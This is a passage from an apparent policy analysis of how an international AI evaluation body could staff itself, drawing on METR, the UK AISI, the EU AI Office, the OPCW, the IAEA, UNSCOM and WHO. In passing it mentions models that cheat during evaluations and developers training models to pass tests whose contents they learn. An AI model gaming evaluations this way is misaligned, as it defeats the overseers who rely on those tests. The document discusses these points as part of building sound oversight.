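The last row comes from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which adds that a few people earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

The table makes UN pay look worse than it is, because METR's staff pay American taxes. At a tax rate of 40%, a reasonable guess for California, METR's March range would be $171,000 to $302,000 after tax, and the pay of a P-5 in Geneva would fall within it. A UN body could come close to matching METR's pay for experienced people if it gave them senior grades, but it could not come close to the companies' pay. The European AI Office, despite its legal powers, would offer its new specialists the lowest pay in the table.

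### What METR and the UK institute show about recruitment

Business Insider visited METR's Berkeley office in July 2026. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the resulting article, puts METR's team at 35 people. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said it would like to be many times larger and could raise the money, but there were not enough suitable people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage limited how many questions METR could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and wished the field had ten times as many people.

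An international body would recruit from the same pool with less to offer. It could try to outbid METR, but that would mostly move evaluators from one independent organization to another without increasing their number, and METR would do fewer evaluations.

The supply is not fixed, however. Chris Painter, METR's president, expects more company employees to join if governments set up clear regulation, even though METR offers no shares, and thinks the field could then grow very fast. This is an employer's hopeful forecast, but it has some support. Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in September 2026, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Transformer names others who left leading companies for government work, including Geoffrey Irving, who went from DeepMind to Britain's AISI, and Simon Möller, who went from Google to the European AI Office. They presumably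 gave up a good deal of money. An international post would attract such people more if it gave them real access to unreleased models, and considerably less if the job were to summarize other people's tests.

AISI is the best evidence that a government can hire quickly. By August 2025, less than two years after its launch, it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer suggests several reasons. AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than the civil service normally does, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, also credits its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI did this without legal powers, since Britain had no law for it to enforce. That may even have helped, because its researchers could spend their time on models instead of preparing legal cases.

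A multilateral body could hire from any member state, which would give it a larger pool than the AI Office has. A founding budget on AISI's scale would depend on what members will pay. AISI's freedom from procedure would be harder to obtain, because many governments would be watching every appointment.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is the nearest thing to a test of this route, since it hires its own staff to examine frontier models. It started in 2024 and hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds that year. Senior posts were harder to fill. In November and December 2024, the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to oversee the testing of general-purpose models. Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that by May 2025 it had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody. By the autumn, that post was still empty and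 the safety unit had no permanent head, according to Transformer. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August.

Transformer's interviewees gave several reasons for the hiring difficulties. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the pay would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete in AI. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few AI experts have European nationality, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer European cities other than Brussels. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI during 2025.

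The citizenship rule is partly political. EU law lets the institutions employ foreigners under certain conditions, and in 2023 the Commission appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France. The Commission later said it would prefer a European for the post of lead scientific adviser. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks the institutions are also more likely to have an informal wish to balance the 27 nationalities than a written quota. An organization with almost 200 member states would face the same pressure from many more countries.

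The Office has still grown, from about 100 staff in May 2025 to more than 125 that autumn, when it planned to add another 35 by the end of the year. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

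Forty people may be too few to run 24 broad evaluations a year, because the AI Office's technologists have other duties. The Commission's 2026 call lists investigating possible infringements, watching the market, dealing with companies and governments, and drafting procedures, alongside building and running evaluations. The earlier base case needed 36 evaluators spending 60% of their time on evaluations. If the technologists spent 30%, the same workload would need 73 people.

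The call was for about 40 contract agents, who would start during 2027. They would work mainly in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and would include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. The technical skills listed cover most of what an evaluation team needs, including model testing, security, and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. An initial contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. Candidates need EU citizenship, two EU languages and a pass in the multiple-choice test, but passing does not guarantee a job.

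The posts also depend on money that the EU had not yet allocated in either its 2027 budget or its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Someone who applied by the deadline of 8 September 2026 could wait between four and almost 16 months to start, and would then have a one-year contract. The contract is formally for "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", although the Commission wants these people to enforce its main AI law. An engineer with a permanent offer from a company would have to accept a lot of uncertainty as well as lower pay.

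People disagree about how large the team should be. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Both numbers come from people who favour strong enforcement, but companies do have good reasons to contest the Office's findings, because fines can reach 3% of their worldwide turnover. If all 40 recruits joined the safety unit, it would have a little over 80 people, about half of Pour Demain's figure, though that figure also covers supervisors in other units. If all 160 staff were on contracts with a six-year limit, the Office would have to replace about 27 people a year to stay the same size.

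### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW has more experience than most international organizations in requiring technical staff to leave. It calls itself a non-career organization, and its regulations, adopted in 1999, normally limit professional staff to seven years in total. The limit does not apply to language staff or to the General Service, which does clerical and support work.

The OPCW's decisions on tenure mostly restate this principle without defending it, but the reasons can be inferred. When posts open regularly, people from more countries get a turn. Staff who know they will leave keep up ties with their own professions, and nobody can spend 30 years building personal power within the organization. The OPCW's largest task, verifying the destruction of chemical stockpiles, would also end eventually, so jobs for life would have been a poor bargain for the states paying for them.

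The limit caused problems early. States had already authorized the Director-General to keep some staff longer, and in November 2011 the OPCW (2011) extended that authority until 29 April 2016. The extension applied only to the verification and inspection of destruction work, and no one could stay more than ten years. The OPCW called the extension a one-time measure that set no precedent.

In December 2014, before that power ran out, the member states allowed the OPCW to rehire former inspectors. Under *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), an inspector could return for up to three years after a full year away, if no other qualified candidate was available. Rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20% of all inspectors. The states described this as exceptional too, and renewed it in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024.

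The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) explains why they keep doing so. Thirty-five inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the end of their normal term in 2023 alone. The pandemic had reduced inspections, so the junior inspectors who might have replaced them had too little field experience. The 2024 decision still required a break in service, though no longer of a full year, and states were due to review the arrangement at the end of 2026.

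A wider reform took longer. States discussed extensions and rehiring for staff in general from 2020 to 2022, and again in 2023. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) records that the vast majority of delegations in the 2023 round supported modest changes. States agreed on extensions, and the OPCW (2023) let the Director-General keep up to ten people at a time beyond seven years, through one-year extensions totaling no more than three years each. They did not agree on rehiring, because some delegations feared that it would further disadvantage regions that already had too few staff. That worry is sensible, since the people with the most experience to offer tend to come from countries that were already well represented.

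In March 2025 the OPCW accepted rehiring after all, but at most 20 rehired people may hold posts at any time. They should normally have been away for three years, although the Director-General can waive this when the work requires it. They can come back only once, for a seven-year term that can't be extended. A specialist could now serve 14 years in two terms separated by a break. States will review the decision in 2027.

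The OPCW has kept its limit on how long staff may stay, but it has spent most of its existence making small exceptions, nearly all of them because some technical knowledge is hard to replace. An AI body that wanted a limit would do well to write the exceptions into its founding regulations, because five years of talks about 20 posts would be far too slow in this field.

### What a seven-year limit would cost

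Suppose an AI evaluation body has 60 professional posts, enough for the 36 evaluators and the lawyers, security staff and managers around them. If everyone stays for exactly seven years and leaves on schedule, then each year

60 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6 people leave,

which means eight or nine departures a year, and as many newcomers. If a newcomer needs one year to learn the job, the share of staff who are fully productive is

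1 − (1 ÷ 7) ≈ 86%,

or about 51 people out of 60. The other nine or so do useful work while they learn, so the body loses less than 14% of its output. On these assumptions a seven-year limit is quite cheap.

These assumptions are optimistic, though. The OPCW's inspector notice suggests a gap of about six months between one person leaving and the next starting, unless the organization starts looking early. People also resign before they have to leave. Allowing for a gap, the productive share becomes (stay − learning time) ÷ (stay + gap), with all times in years.

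| Assumptions | People leaving each year | Fully productive, out of 60 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year stay, one year to learn, no gap | 8.6 | 51 (86%) |
| Seven-year stay, six months to learn, no gap | 8.6 | 56 (93%) |
| Seven-year stay, one year to learn, no gap, ten people at any time on extensions | 7.1 | 53 (88%) |
| Seven-year stay, one year to learn, six-month gap | 8.0 | 48 (80%) |
| Six-year stay, one year to learn, no gap | 10.0 | 50 (83%) |
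| Four-year stay, one year to learn, six-month gap | 13.3 | 40 (67%) |

Early resignations do the most damage. If the average evaluator left after four years for a company or a better-paid institute, few would reach the tenure limit, so it would hardly matter. An organization in that position should worry about pay, access and interesting work before tenure. Four years is only an illustration, because no published figures show how long AI evaluators stay in their jobs, but the departures from the AI Office to AISI suggest that early exits are a real risk.

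Extensions for ten people raise the productive share by only two percentage points, but they are valuable because they keep the most experienced staff, a benefit the average doesn't measure. A tenure limit always removes the people with the longest experience, as the OPCW found when 21 team leaders reached the end of their terms in one year. At an AI body, those would be the people who have negotiated access with every major developer and can tell from a transcript when a model has cheated.

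Departures can also bunch together, as they did at the OPCW in 2023. A new body would probably hire most of its staff in its first two years, since governments want results quickly. If it had 60 posts, it would later lose almost all its original staff over two consecutive years, with about 30 people reaching the limit in each. Giving the first recruits contracts of different lengths would spread out the departures, but it would also mean offering some good people less time than others.

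### Whether turnover keeps knowledge fresh

Tenure limits seem easier to justify in AI than in most fields, where it is less obvious that new staff are worth the loss of experienced ones. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown more than twentyfold since March 2025, and someone who joined a secretariat seven years ago would have arrived before GPT-3. Recruits from AI companies know how developers train and test current models, and much of that knowledge is never published. AI may also take over more of the testing, so a body that gave 60 people permanent jobs today would be guessing what skills it will need in the 2040s.

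However, a seven-year limit replaces staff too slowly to achieve this. With 60 posts, only about 17 people would have arrived within the previous two years. Keeping up with AI by having only staff that recent would mean replacing 30 people a year. If each new arrival took a year to learn the job, half the staff would be learning at any time, and the organization could not do much evaluation.

How up to date technical staff are probably depends more on their daily work than on when they were hired. An evaluator who tests unreleased models every month sees new abilities before almost anyone outside the companies, but one who spends most of the week on correspondence and briefings will fall behind within a year or two. Protecting time for research and building new tests would do more to keep staff up to date than shortening the limit on how long they may stay, and it would also make the job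 easier to fill.

Fairness between countries is the better argument for a limit. With eight or nine vacancies a year, a body that started with mostly British and American evaluators could hire people from other countries as they gained experience. Permanent contracts would keep the staff mostly British and American for decades, and governments without a national institute would have little reason to trust the body's findings or keep funding it. A seven-year limit would be a tolerable way to avoid this if the body made exceptions, as the OPCW has, for the few people it most needed to keep.

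## Borrowing staff from national institutes

An international body that can't hire enough evaluators could borrow some from the national institutes that already employ them, usually for a year or two. Secondment can also ease the pay problem, because the institute can keep paying the evaluators their usual salaries. But a borrowed evaluator has two employers, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one the evaluator is working for, a problem the UN faced with its inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s.

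### How a loan works

Usually the host describes a task and asks governments for candidates. It is safer for the host to make the final choice, because a government that chooses alone may send whoever it can spare, or someone it wants there for its own reasons. The host and the lending employer agree on who pays for salary, insurance and travel, how long the posting lasts and who can end it early. The host directs the daily work. The secondee agrees in writing to follow only the host's instructions and to keep its information confidential, and the lending employer promises to take the person back into the same or a similar job.

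A secondee's legal employer can be either the home institute or the international organization. American federal employees, for example, can go to an international organization on a "detail", which keeps them employed by their home agency, or by "transfer", which puts them on the organization's staff with a right to be re-employed by the agency afterwards. The daily work may be identical, but the organization can discipline or dismiss its own staff, whereas it can only send someone on a detail back to their agency.

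The sending state often pays for the staff it lends. When EU governments lend national experts to the European Commission, the home employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission usually adds a living allowance. In a reimbursed loan, the host repays the lender, so a poor country can afford to lend staff as easily as a rich one. Under a junior officer scheme, which is closer to sponsorship than to lending, a government pays for a young professional to spend a few years at the organization, often with no job to return to, and hopes the organization will later hire that person.

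### The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA employs some specialists, called cost-free experts, at a member state's expense. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* describes how this works in the safeguards department, which runs nuclear inspections. The department sends out a written proposal for a task, and Britain accepts or declines it after weighing its own capabilities and priorities. The department then selects the expert, who becomes an IAEA official, and Britain pays the IAEA for the expert's employment costs plus overheads. Specialists who work only part-time are consultants instead and normally stay on their own employer's payroll.

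In the United States, Brookhaven National Laboratory runs the office that finds candidates. It defines a cost-free expert as someone with a special skill not readily available among the IAEA's professional staff, working on a task that the IAEA's budget cannot finance. American candidates send their applications to this office, so a government laboratory has some influence over who the IAEA hires.

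Britain supplied three cost-free experts between 2021 and 2024, each for a first term of two years. One interpreted satellite images, one helped to improve the databases in which the IAEA keeps states' nuclear accounts, and one was a communications officer, whose skills are not rare. The satellite analyst's posting was also odd for a temporary loan, because Britain had provided an analyst when the IAEA set up its imagery unit in 2001 and sent another in 2020, who was due to stay until January 2025. By then, the IAEA had a permanent need for people who could read satellite images, and the loan was filling a gap in the budget.

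These experts come through the IAEA's member state support programmes, which also provide equipment, training and research. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists 24 programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission. The United States, Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all have one. Britain's programme contributed more than £5 million to over 35 tasks in three years.

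The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that sixteen states have agreements to send junior professional officers to the agency, and that these states paid for 57 officers across the whole agency in the two years to June 2025. Brookhaven gives the age range as 18 to 32. Many of the most experienced AI evaluators would fall within that range, so a "junior" scheme might attract some senior people if the pay were good enough.

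Borrowing staff also requires permanent staff to manage the process. ingo.work's *Team Leader (SG-Support Programmes)(P4)*, a copy of an IAEA vacancy from June 2026, describes a team that reviews every new task its department proposes to the support programmes and manages the recruitment of cost-free experts and junior officers. An AI body would need a smaller version of this team before its first secondee arrived.

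### How far the IAEA depends on contributions

*Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025) puts the regular budget of the IAEA's safeguards department, which states fund through compulsory contributions, at €167.7 million a year for 2024–2025. In 2023 the department spent a further €28.4 million from voluntary contributions, about 14% of the two amounts combined, although the years differ slightly. The share was also about 14% in 2004, when the IAEA spent $103.7 million on safeguards from its regular budget and $16.3 million from voluntary sources (IAEA, *Annual Report 2004*).

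Outside contributions are concentrated in certain kinds of work. The regular budget pays for inspections, while the IAEA says that improvements to its capabilities are "evermore dependent" on outside contributions. Findlay's list of what the 2025 regular budget left wholly or partly unfunded includes about €3.2 million for training, €10.3 million for providing instruments and related services, and €5.7 million for updating computer systems. The 14% also probably leaves out most help in kind, such as the free use of a nuclear plant for a training course. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records 78 staff training courses in a year, 34 of them outside Vienna and mainly at states' nuclear facilities, and says these rely heavily on the facilities and people that states provide.

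Voluntary funding can also fall quickly. The IAEA as a whole received €31.9 million (11%) less of it in 2024 than in the year before, while the number of posts that depend on it grew. An AI body that relied on donations to pay half its evaluators could lose several of them to one country's budget cuts. The IAEA hopes to make this funding steadier by asking donors for sustained commitments and exploring a fund for company donations. An AI body could hardly adopt such a fund if the donors were the companies whose models it tested.

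The IAEA keeps some work for its regular staff. Findlay explains that states cannot use voluntary money or cost-free experts to fill regular safeguards posts, even when the IAEA has frozen those posts for lack of funds. This rule can leave posts empty when money is short. In June 2025, 199 of the IAEA's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment.

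The IAEA's evaluations of states are the clearest example of this division of labour between outside experts and staff. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model of a secret nuclear facility, with standard times for processing enough material for a weapon. The IAEA uses the model to estimate how quickly a given state could process that much material. But the group that evaluates each state consists of the department's own staff.

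In practice the distinction is less clear. Cost-free experts are also IAEA officials, and the British analyst's reading of satellite images was part of the information that such judgements draw on. The IAEA (2025) reported that voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of the €10.4 million annual cost of its extra monitoring in Iran, probably its most politically sensitive work at the time. Even so, the IAEA can tell a suspicious state that its own officials reached the conclusion, which the UN could not always say in Iraq.

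### UNSCOM and its borrowed inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. The people who could recognize a disguised weapons plant worked for armies, defence ministries and national laboratories, so Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, borrowed them. Some came for a single inspection and others for much longer. Their governments generally kept paying their salaries, and UNSCOM covered travel and living costs.

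For several years this worked well. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its biologists traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to culture bacteria, and found far more than the country's hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. A newly hired UN staff probably could not have done this so soon, because hardly anyone outside national weapons and defence programmes knew what to look for.

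Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, so UNSCOM also turned to national intelligence services. The United States flew U-2 reconnaissance planes for UNSCOM. Other governments, including Israel's, supplied information and helped analyse what the inspectors collected. From 1996 some inspectors carried equipment to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, hoping to learn how Iraq moved hidden material before an inspection. UNSCOM relied on foreign agencies to decode and translate the recordings because it could not do so itself. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led many of the inspections, resigned in August 1998. He said that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping that year and that UNSCOM no longer controlled the resulting intelligence.

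In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the inspections to listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. In March, the *Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling UNSCOM. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. The reports and his denial may both be true, since an organization may not know what some of its borrowed staff and equipment are doing.

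By then the inspections had stopped. The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and UNSCOM never went back. It is uncertain how much the spying contributed to the end of inspections. Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the start, had expelled the Americans among them in 1997 after accusing them of espionage, and would surely have found other complaints. But the newspaper reports showed that the espionage accusation was at least partly true, and UNSCOM's critics on the Security Council, Russia above all, could use it to argue for a new organization.

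The loans made it hard for UNSCOM to control its own staff. Governments proposed many of the inspectors, paid them and would decide their next jobs, and UNSCOM's leaders had few ways to find out who else was reading their reports. The loans did not cause all of the spying, since a person with a UN contract can spy too, and a hidden receiver works no matter who employs the inspectors.

### What UNMOVIC changed

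In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Council wanted UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became the commission's chairman.

UNMOVIC's inspectors signed UN contracts, and the UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so no government could recall an inspector by stopping a salary. New inspectors took a UN course of several weeks on weapons, inspection methods and the UN's legal rights. The course also covered Iraq's history and culture, because some UNSCOM teams had a reputation for behaving like an occupying army. Inspectors reported to Blix, not to their governments. Blix still accepted tips from intelligence services about where to look,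 but said UNMOVIC would give them no information in return.

Hiring inspectors as UN employees made it harder for UNMOVIC to draw on national expertise. Under UNSCOM, a government could lend a missile designer for three weeks and keep paying the salary. UNMOVIC needed people who would take a UN contract and leave their government's service, at least temporarily, which presumably put off specialists with good jobs in national laboratories. It kept some of UNSCOM's veterans, but many of its inspectors had never worked in Iraq, and critics in Washington complained about their inexperience. Intelligence services also had less reason to share their best material with an organization that gave them nothing in return.

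UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq between 27 November 2002 and March 2003, when it left shortly before the American-led invasion. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had many of them destroyed, but it found no chemical or biological stockpiles. After the invasion, an American-led search with far more people found none either, which showed that UNMOVIC had been more accurate than the intelligence services that doubted it.

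The comparison is slightly unfair to UNSCOM, because UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's files and methods, and by 1998 borrowed experts had already dealt with most of Iraq's arsenal.

### The UN's limits on free staff

UN peacekeeping grew quickly in the early 1990s, and the peacekeeping department filled many of its headquarters jobs with military officers whom governments lent free of charge, known as gratis personnel. Most came from rich countries, because poorer ones could not afford to keep an officer in New York. Developing countries objected that the lenders were gaining influence and jobs without the normal competition. Borrowing officers also hid part of the cost of peacekeeping, so member states never had to decide whether they were willing to pay it.

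In September 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out most of these loans. The UN could still borrow people for a limited and specified period to do very specialized work that its own staff could not do, or as urgent, temporary help with a new or expanded mandate. It could also continue to use junior professional officers.

The lent officers had left by early 1999, and the department struggled without them. In 2000 a UN review led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi found that 32 military officers at headquarters were responsible for planning and supporting 27,000 troops in the field. The developing countries' complaint was fair, but the Assembly had removed the free staff before it was ready to pay for enough replacements.

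These rules apply to the UN Secretariat, and separate organizations such as the IAEA make their own. An AI evaluation unit inside the Secretariat could probably use the exception for specialized work, at least at first. It could not rely on loans permanently, so it would need a regular budget for those posts within a few years.

### Which AI institutes could lend

Britain's AISI is the most obvious lender because it has a large technical staff, while the European AI Office is short of people for its own enforcement work. The American centre has close contact with the leading developers, but the US government refuses to cede authority over AI to international bodies and may not want to lend them its evaluators. Most of the other institutes are small or have a structure that complicates lending. Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The French institute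 is a partnership of existing public bodies, so one of those bodies would have to release the staff member.

Some institutes have already agreed to exchange staff. In April 2024 Britain and the United States announced that their institutes would explore personnel exchanges and test at least one publicly available model together. The following month Britain and Canada agreed on a partnership that includes exchanges and secondments. These were statements of intent between close allies who already share intelligence. A multilateral host would have staff from countries that the lenders trust much less, so its agreements would need much more detailed rules on protecting secrets and on who can give borrowed staff instructions.

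Lending two people greatly reduces the work a small institute can do. Under the earlier assumptions, two evaluators can complete four single-risk evaluations with existing tests in a year, or slightly more than one broad evaluation. Two people are about 2% of AISI's technical staff, but 17% of the evaluators at an institute that has 12, two in each of six specialties. If both are biologists, the smaller institute cannot test for biological risks until they return.

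If all ten members of the Network lent two people each, the international body would have 20, a little over half of the 36 evaluators in the base case. With two-year postings, it would need ten new secondees every year, and many would leave soon after learning the job. The loans would not increase the number of evaluators worldwide. They would save work only if the lenders accepted the body's results and stopped running the same tests themselves. Five institutes that each test the same release could then pool their effort, but a government that still repeated every test at home would have two fewer people to do it.

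A small institute might still gain from lending staff. They may never see an unreleased model at home, and someone who has spent two years testing such models abroad would return with skills that are hard to learn from a course. The institute would want that person to bring back as much knowledge as possible, while the developers would want their confidential information protected. Any agreement therefore has to let secondees use their general skills at home without disclosing what they learned about particular models.

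### Testing a model from one's own country

A secondee might go easy on a model from their own country out of patriotism, or because their government has publicly said that its companies are safe. The simplest safeguard would be to bar secondees from evaluating their own country's models, but because the leading developers are mostly American, this rule would exclude American secondees from much of the important work, and they are often the people who know those systems best.

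Nationality is also a crude guide to bias. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, so a French evaluator could have as much reason to want an American model to do badly as an American has to want it to do well. The home institute's past statements about a model may matter more. If the institute has published a favourable assessment, its secondee would be checking the work of colleagues and perhaps of a future boss.

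In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, so American government evaluators worked on American models alongside British colleagues. Cooperation between two allies is an easier case than cooperation in a larger body, but a similar arrangement could work there. Secondees could build and run tests on a model from their own country, while somebody from another country led the evaluation and signed the conclusions. They would not join the team if their own institute had already assessed that model.

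China is a harder case because it is not in the Network. A body that borrowed only from Network members would have no Chinese secondees, and Beijing could dismiss its findings about Chinese models as the work of rivals. The IAEA takes help from China, Russia and the United States, which shows that rivals can lend to the same organization. But it does so under treaties that all three accept, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

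### Safeguards for borrowed evaluators

The IAEA's practice and the UN's troubles suggest a handful of protections, each of which deals with a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The host selects the secondee | A government sends somebody for its own purposes | Governments still decide whom to propose |
| International contract for a fixed term | The home government controls the salary and can recall an evaluator who displeases it | The secondee's next job is still at home |
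| Undertaking of loyalty | The secondee follows instructions from home | The host has to notice a breach before it can act on one |
| Mixed-nationality teams | One country controls an evaluation or its raw data | Allies may want the same result |
| No reporting home | The lender uses an evaluation to gather intelligence or learns the findings early | People remember what they have seen |
| Repayment from a common budget | Only rich countries can afford to lend | Small institutes still lose scarce staff |

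The international contract probably matters most, because it gives the host power to enforce the undertaking and the ban on reporting home. But a cost-free expert earns what the IAEA pays, while someone who stays on the home payroll can keep a higher salary, so an AI body that insisted on its own contracts would bring back part of the pay problem that loans were supposed to solve. It could let lenders top up salaries, but then a government would again be paying the evaluator directly. Requiring the contract still seems worthwhile for anyone who sees unreleased models, even if the body loses some recruits. Secondees who only teach courses or improve statistical methods could stay on their home payroll without much risk.

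Mixed-nationality teams would have helped against the eavesdropping in Iraq only if the members from other countries had understood the equipment. An international body evaluating AI would need at least two people from different countries who can read the code and logs of each evaluation, which takes up more of the limited supply of engineers.

The IAEA's division of labour would also need some changes, because a developer that learns the contents of an AI test can train a model to pass it. In nuclear inspections, outsiders can safely help design a measuring instrument, since uranium gives the same reading whether or not its owner knows how the detector works. For AI evaluations, seconded staff could help with general tools, elicitation methods and training, while permanent staff kept the hidden test questions, negotiated access with developers and made the final judgement on each model.

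## Rosters of outside experts

An international body needs some specialists for only a few weeks, while a secondment takes an evaluator away from a national institute for a year or two. For short tasks, the body could call on a roster of outside experts. It might want a virologist to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, or an electrical engineer to check a test about attacks on power grids, and neither would have enough to do in a permanent post. Compiling a roster is much easier than making sure that enough of the experts on it are free, prepared and without a conflict of interest in the week when a developer opens access to its model.

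### From nomination to review

Governments nominate the UN's investigators of chemical and biological attacks, while experts applied directly for the EU's AI panel. A government is more likely to accept findings from people it nominated, but officials tend to name people they already know. Open applications reach a wider group but take longer to sort. The organization then checks candidates' qualifications, employers, research funding and shareholdings, and trains those it accepts in its own procedures. Even excellent microbiologists and programmers may need this training, because they may never have sealed a sample so that it would count as evidence or kept test logs that a company's lawyers will read.

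When a task comes up, staff describe it, search the roster and ask who is free. They have to check for conflicts of interest again, because someone who had no ties to a company last year may since have accepted a grant from it. Conflicts also depend on the task. Shares in Google should rule an expert out of testing Gemini, and probably out of testing its rivals. The expert then signs a contract on pay, insurance, confidentiality and ownership of the results. Each step may take only a few days, but METR had just ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5. Members of an AI roster would need to sign most of the paperwork when they join, so that only the conflict check remains when they are needed.

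After each assignment, the organization should record whether the expert arrived on time, worked carefully and got results that others could reproduce. This review is easy to skip when staff are busy with the next task, but without it the organization knows little about its experts beyond what they wrote in their applications.

### Experts who advise and experts who test

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* distinguishes expert consultants, who advise on how to plan and run an investigation, from qualified experts, who join the team that investigates. An AI body would need the same separation. A professor can draw on decades of experience to advise on a test from home in the evenings, but running the test takes several uninterrupted weeks, secure computers and skill with current models.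 An organization that counts both kinds of expert together will overestimate how much testing it can do.

WHO has long relied on outside advisers. Its Director-General appoints them to expert advisory panels, which are standing lists of experts on subjects such as food safety and drug dependence. There are a few dozen panels with several hundred members in total. Appointments last up to four years and can be renewed. Members answer questions by correspondence, and WHO chooses from among them when it convenes an expert committee. It covers their travel and living costs but pays no fee, so their employers in effect donate their time. Advisers who are unpaid by WHO are often paid by someone else, and this became a public dispute for WHO after the 2009 flu pandemic.

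Experts on a roster can advise quickly because they don't have to travel. WHO keeps a separate roster for international health emergencies, to which each country can propose one expert. WHO drew mostly from this roster to form a committee on the new coronavirus. The committee first met by teleconference on 22 January 2020, three weeks after WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, and its members disagreed about whether to declare an international emergency. They met again on 30 January and advised declaring one, which the Director-General did the same day.

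For fieldwork, WHO uses the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which dates from 2000. Its members are more than 300 public health agencies, laboratories, universities and aid groups, which have sent more than 3,000 people to outbreaks. When a country asks for help, WHO tells the partners what skills it needs and they offer staff. In the most urgent cases, the first people can leave within a day or two. A typical assignment lasts four to six weeks. WHO pays for travel and living costs, and the home institution keeps paying the salary.

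Like WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), an AI body could make standing agreements with partner institutions, such as METR, SecureBio, universities and security firms. The partners would know which of their people were free, so the body would not have to track hundreds of individuals. But partners can only send people they can spare. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015, WHO needed more staff for longer than GOARN's partners could easily supply. A major model release would cause the same shortage on a smaller scale, because METR and SecureBio would probably be testing that model themselves.

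### The UN's roster of weapons investigators

The General Assembly created the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987 to investigate reported uses of chemical or biological weapons. The OPCW now handles most chemical cases, but no permanent organization investigates biological attacks. Any UN member state can ask for an investigation if it has convincing evidence. According to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, the Secretary-General can then send a team at short notice from the mechanism's roster of outside experts.

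By July 2026 governments had nominated 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2025) reported that in late 2024 UNODA was in communication with only 56% of the qualified experts, counting anyone who had replied or taken a training course at least once since December 2021. UNODA holds an exercise each year to see who responds and who would be available, and governments can ask how their own nominees did.

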